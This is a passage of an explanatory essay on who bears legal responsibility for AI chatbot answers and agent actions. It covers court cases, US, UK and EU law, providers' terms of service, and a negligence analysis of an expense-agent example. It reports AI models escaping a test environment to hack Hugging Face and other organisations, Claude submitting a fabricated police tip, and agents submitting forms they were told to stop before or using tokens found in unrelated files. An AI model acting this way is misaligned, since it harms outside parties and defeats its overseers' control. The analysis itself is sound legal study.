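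A company also has to decide who is responsible for the information the agent relies on. Heil (2026), in a blog post also called *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, points out that a reviewer who compares an AI's answer with its source confirms only that the two agree. Someone else has to keep the source correct. In the expense job, nobody was responsible for the list of categories, so an obsolete option stayed on it for years.

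Organisational charts might eventually record some of this. *Here's what the AI-native org chart could look like* (Stoller, 2026) describes charts that could track system access and spending authority as well as where agents fit in. For the expense agent, the useful entries would be its owner's name, the systems that act on its output, and the largest payment it can trigger before a person has to look at the receipt.

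## Legal responsibility for AI answers and AI actions

The company may hold its head of finance accountable for the £640 paid by mistake, but that arrangement doesn't bind anyone outside the company. Outsiders' claims depend on liability, a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty.

A wrong answer usually does harm through a person who relies on it. If a chatbot gives a company officer the wrong deadline for a tax return and the officer believes it, the company files late. Any legal claim then has to address whether that belief was reasonable. An agent that can send, buy, delete or publish can do harm without anyone believing what it says. It might email an employee's medical receipt to the whole sales team, and that employee may never have used an AI or accepted any terms of use.

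### A chatbot's wrong answer

The best-known ruling on a wrong AI answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, on the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

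The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. Air Canada had to owe Moffatt a duty of care, its statement had to be untrue or misleading, and it had to have made the statement carelessly. Moffatt had to have reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal said the airline was in effect describing the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt the fare difference of $650.88, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

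The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly, supplying neither the contract terms it relied on nor any information about how the chatbot worked. A commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the ruling an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

Moffatt brought a claim against a company whose chatbot had described that company's fares. An officer who asks ChatGPT about tax has a harder case against OpenAI, because OpenAI isn't describing its own services and warns users that answers may be wrong.

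In a later US case, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI partly because of such warnings. ChatGPT had told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, stood accused of embezzlement. The journalist doubted this, checked it and never published it. The court found that a reader in the journalist's position, who had seen the warnings, wouldn't have taken the output as fact. Walters also hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that the statement had done any damage. The case is an exception to the usual pattern because the person allegedly harmed by the answer hadn't asked the question, but the result still depended heavily on whether anyone had believed the answer.

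### Lawyers who file unchecked work

Moffatt could reasonably rely on a chatbot, but a lawyer who signs a court filing has a duty to check it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited nonexistent cases generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and received the answer yes. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but under the federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. The lawyers worsened their position by continuing to defend the cases after others had questioned them.

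The American Bar Association's advisory Formal Opinion 512 (2024) lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task but leaves the lawyer responsible for the work. England's High Court was blunter in *Ayinde* (2025), a ruling on two sets of false citations. In one set, 18 of the 45 authorities didn't exist, and the solicitor had relied on the client's research. The court warned that lawyers could face contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

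These duties apply to the filing, so they should be the same whether the lawyer pasted in a chatbot's paragraph or an agent prepared the whole brief. But an agent with access to the court's filing system could submit the brief before the lawyer has read it.

### Why the agent isn't liable itself

A legal person, such as a company, can own property, make contracts and be sued. AI agents are not legal persons. In law, "agent" normally means a person who acts for another. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" rather than as agents.

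The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the EU consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic person". More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and the EU did not pursue the idea. An agent has no money to pay damages, so making it liable could leave a victim with nothing while protecting the company behind it.

Courts therefore look for a person or company to attribute the act to. With a human employee this is fairly simple, because an employer is generally liable for an employee's carelessness at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. That rule requires the employee to have committed a legal wrong, which software can't do. Someone harmed by an AI agent usually has to show that its user or developer was careless, or that the product was defective. If nobody was careless and no stricter rule applies, the victim may have no claim.

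### Purchases and other contracts

US contract law dealt with automated buying long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which every state except New York has adopted, covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) also protects contracts made by electronic agents, if the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

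Suppose the expense agent has a company card and orders a £900 subscription to a receipt scanner. Under the US rules, the lack of human review wouldn't invalidate the order. Even if the agent's brief prohibited purchases, a court would probably hold the company to the order, because the company gave the agent the card and the seller had no way to know about the prohibition. The outcome is less clear if the agent found the card details in an unrelated file, as the agent in the PocketOS deletion found its token.

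The 1999 act also lets an individual undo some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as ordering 100 units instead of 10, if the agent gave them no chance to correct the mistake. Errors by the agent itself fall under the ordinary law of mistake.

Singapore's Court of Appeal considered such a mistake in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine, which ran the exchange, reversed the trades. B2C2, which had profited from them, sued for breach of contract, and Quoine argued that the trades rested on a mistake. The software did only what its programmer had told it to do, so the court considered what the programmer had known and intended, and it ruled for B2C2. That reasoning is hard to apply to a language model, because its developer and user may never have imagined the purchase it makes.

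### California's bar on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under this section, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

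The section doesn't make anyone automatically liable. A defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The California Legislature's Senate floor analysis, *AB 316*, notes that amendments in September 2025 clarified how the bill affects defences and evidence. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

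The word "used" in the section matters for delegated work because it covers a company whose agent runs on a model built by another company. If the agent deletes a customer's files, the company using it can't avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent acted independently. It can still argue that the developer was partly at fault, and the developer can blame the company's instructions or the permissions it gave the agent. The section doesn't settle how to divide the blame between them.

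A lawsuit against OpenAI may test the new section. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued in San Francisco in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission. The complaint cites section 1714.46 to prevent OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the agents did the hacking.

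OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The word "knowingly" may be a larger obstacle for LASST than the agents' autonomy. Section 1714.46 removes a defence, but LASST would still have to prove what OpenAI's staff knew. The section also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", but the agents hacked Hugging Face, not LASST. The nonprofit wants a ruling on responsibility and a court order to prevent further attacks, a request Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

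California has since brought its own case against OpenAI over the same attack. The company responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

### Defective products and human oversight in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly covers software, and therefore AI systems. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect in its product, even if it was not careless. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

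However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, or lost or corrupted data. Property and data used only for work don't count. A manufacturer could therefore be liable if its defective agent wiped a family's photos, but not if it wiped a company's booking database. The directive doesn't cover the £640 payment either, because it is a purely financial loss to a business.

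The directive may also treat answers and actions differently. Its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong health advice in a newspaper didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A manufacturer could argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is information too, but that argument is much weaker when an AI agent deletes a file. Even for answers, the court hasn't decided whether chatbots differ from a newspaper column because their software's design affects their accuracy.

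The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, a provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company couldn't meet that standard by naming a junior colleague who lacks the time to check the system's output or the authority to reject it.

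These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay hardly matters for the expense folder, since matching receipts isn't normally a high-risk use. It could become one if the company used the exceptions list to evaluate employees' behavior.

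### What terms of service can and cannot do

Providers' contracts make users responsible for most of the checking. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms required users to evaluate output before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms warned users not to rely on outputs or actions without confirming their accuracy. Microsoft's October 2025 terms for consumer Copilot went further, describing the product as "for entertainment purposes only".

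Both OpenAI and Anthropic also capped what a US consumer could recover. OpenAI's limit was the greater of $100 or the fees paid over the previous 12 months, and Anthropic's was the greater of $100 or six months' fees. For someone paying $20 a month, the cap was $240 with OpenAI and $120 with Anthropic, however large the loss. Their standard business contracts generally set the cap at 12 months' fees. Those contracts also promised to defend customers against certain copyright claims over the output, but that promise would not help a company whose AI agent paid the wrong employee.

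Telling users to check an agent's action before relying on it makes less sense than telling them to check an AI's answer, because the agent may already have sent an email by the time they can review it.

A contract also can't take away the rights of people who never agreed to it. The employee whose medical receipt went to the sales team hasn't accepted a $100 limit. The terms may determine whether the company can recover its costs from the provider, or may require the company to cover the provider's costs.

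A contract also can't remove all liability between the parties. UK law doesn't let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. A manufacturer can't contract out of the EU's product liability rules. California's Civil Code doesn't let a contract excuse a party from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented eyewitness account of a real, unsolved murder. Anthropic was testing the model by having it make up and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page.

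Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the fullest timeline. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but didn't prohibit submitting forms. The police system marked the email as spam, and no officer read it. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September and stopped the test that day. It told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission.

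The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic replied that it had told them as soon as it finished its technical review, and that Claude seemed only to be producing example content for the task. Whatever Claude's purpose was, it would have made no difference to a detective who read the tip.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The damage does seem to have been minimal, but that depended on the spam filter. Novaknown reports that in another test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but several times Claude submitted them because it expected another confirmation page.

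Anthropic had both developed the model and put it to work, so there was no separate user to share the responsibility. It would still be difficult to find an offence, because Pennsylvania's law on false reports depends on what a person knew, and nobody at Anthropic is reported to have known about the tip before 28 September. The police also did not suffer the kind of loss that normally supports a claim for damages.

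Suppose the tip had named a real man and detectives had searched his home. He would have had no contract with Anthropic and no way to check the model's work. He could argue that the company was careless to let a model submit forms on live websites, and that a false statement was a foreseeable result. Anthropic could reply that the harm came from the police's decision to search. The man's argument would have been stronger if the search had taken place between 28 September and 7 October, when people at Anthropic knew the tip was false but hadn't yet told the police.

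### The European Commission's inquiries

As of 6 December 2026, the European Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings, possibly in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described the EU as already investigating, which overstated the formal position.

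The European Commission's AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. It did so after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

The main legal dispute is over the AI Act's exemption for research. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. Stanciuc reports the opposing argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption has a sensible purpose, since developers need to be able to test dangerous behaviour. But a hacked organisation suffers the same harm whether or not the agent was being tested.

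If the Commission found a breach, it could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. A fine wouldn't compensate the organisations that the agents hacked, so they would have to bring their own claims.

### The expense job and the value of a recorded review

The table applies these rules to the expense job, assuming that the company is in England.

| What goes wrong | Likely legal position | Effect of a recorded human review |
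|---|---|---|
| The officer follows a chatbot's wrong tax advice | The company still owes the tax | May show reasonable care and so avoid a penalty |
| An accepted workbook pays an employee £640 by mistake | The company can usually reclaim the money | Little, because a careless payer can still reclaim it |
| The agent orders a £900 subscription | The company probably has to pay | Approval by someone with authority makes the contract harder to dispute |
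| The agent emails an employee's medical receipt to colleagues | The employee may have a data protection claim against the company | May show that the company took precautions, or that it ignored a warning |

The employee might be allowed to keep some of the £640 if they spent it in good faith and repaying it would now be unfair. That depends on what the employee knew and did, and hardly on whether an AI agent or a clerk chose the category.

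A review matters most where liability depends on carelessness. In a 1947 case, the US judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by its size, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose reading the agent's outgoing emails takes five minutes, or £3 of staff time, and there is a 2% chance that one of them would cost a supplier £640. The expected loss is £12.80, so the company should read them. English courts weigh similar factors but do not apply a formula. The supplier would still have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, and courts are reluctant to find one for purely financial loss between strangers.

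The reviewer's actions matter under this test. A record that someone read every email before it went out is good evidence of care, but a record that someone approved 300 emails in a minute could help the supplier instead. A sample of 40 receipts is poor evidence that anyone looked at the emails.

The record can also help the AI's developer if the company sues over a defective agent, because the developer may point to the signature as proof that a person had the chance to catch the error. That argument should reduce the company's claim only if the reviewer could realistically have found the error. Courts have not yet settled how much weight to give an approval that was mostly a formality.

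Human involvement sometimes changes which rules apply. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (2016) restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A human review may take a decision outside that restriction if the reviewer can change the decision and actually considers it, but merely clicking "approve" is not enough.
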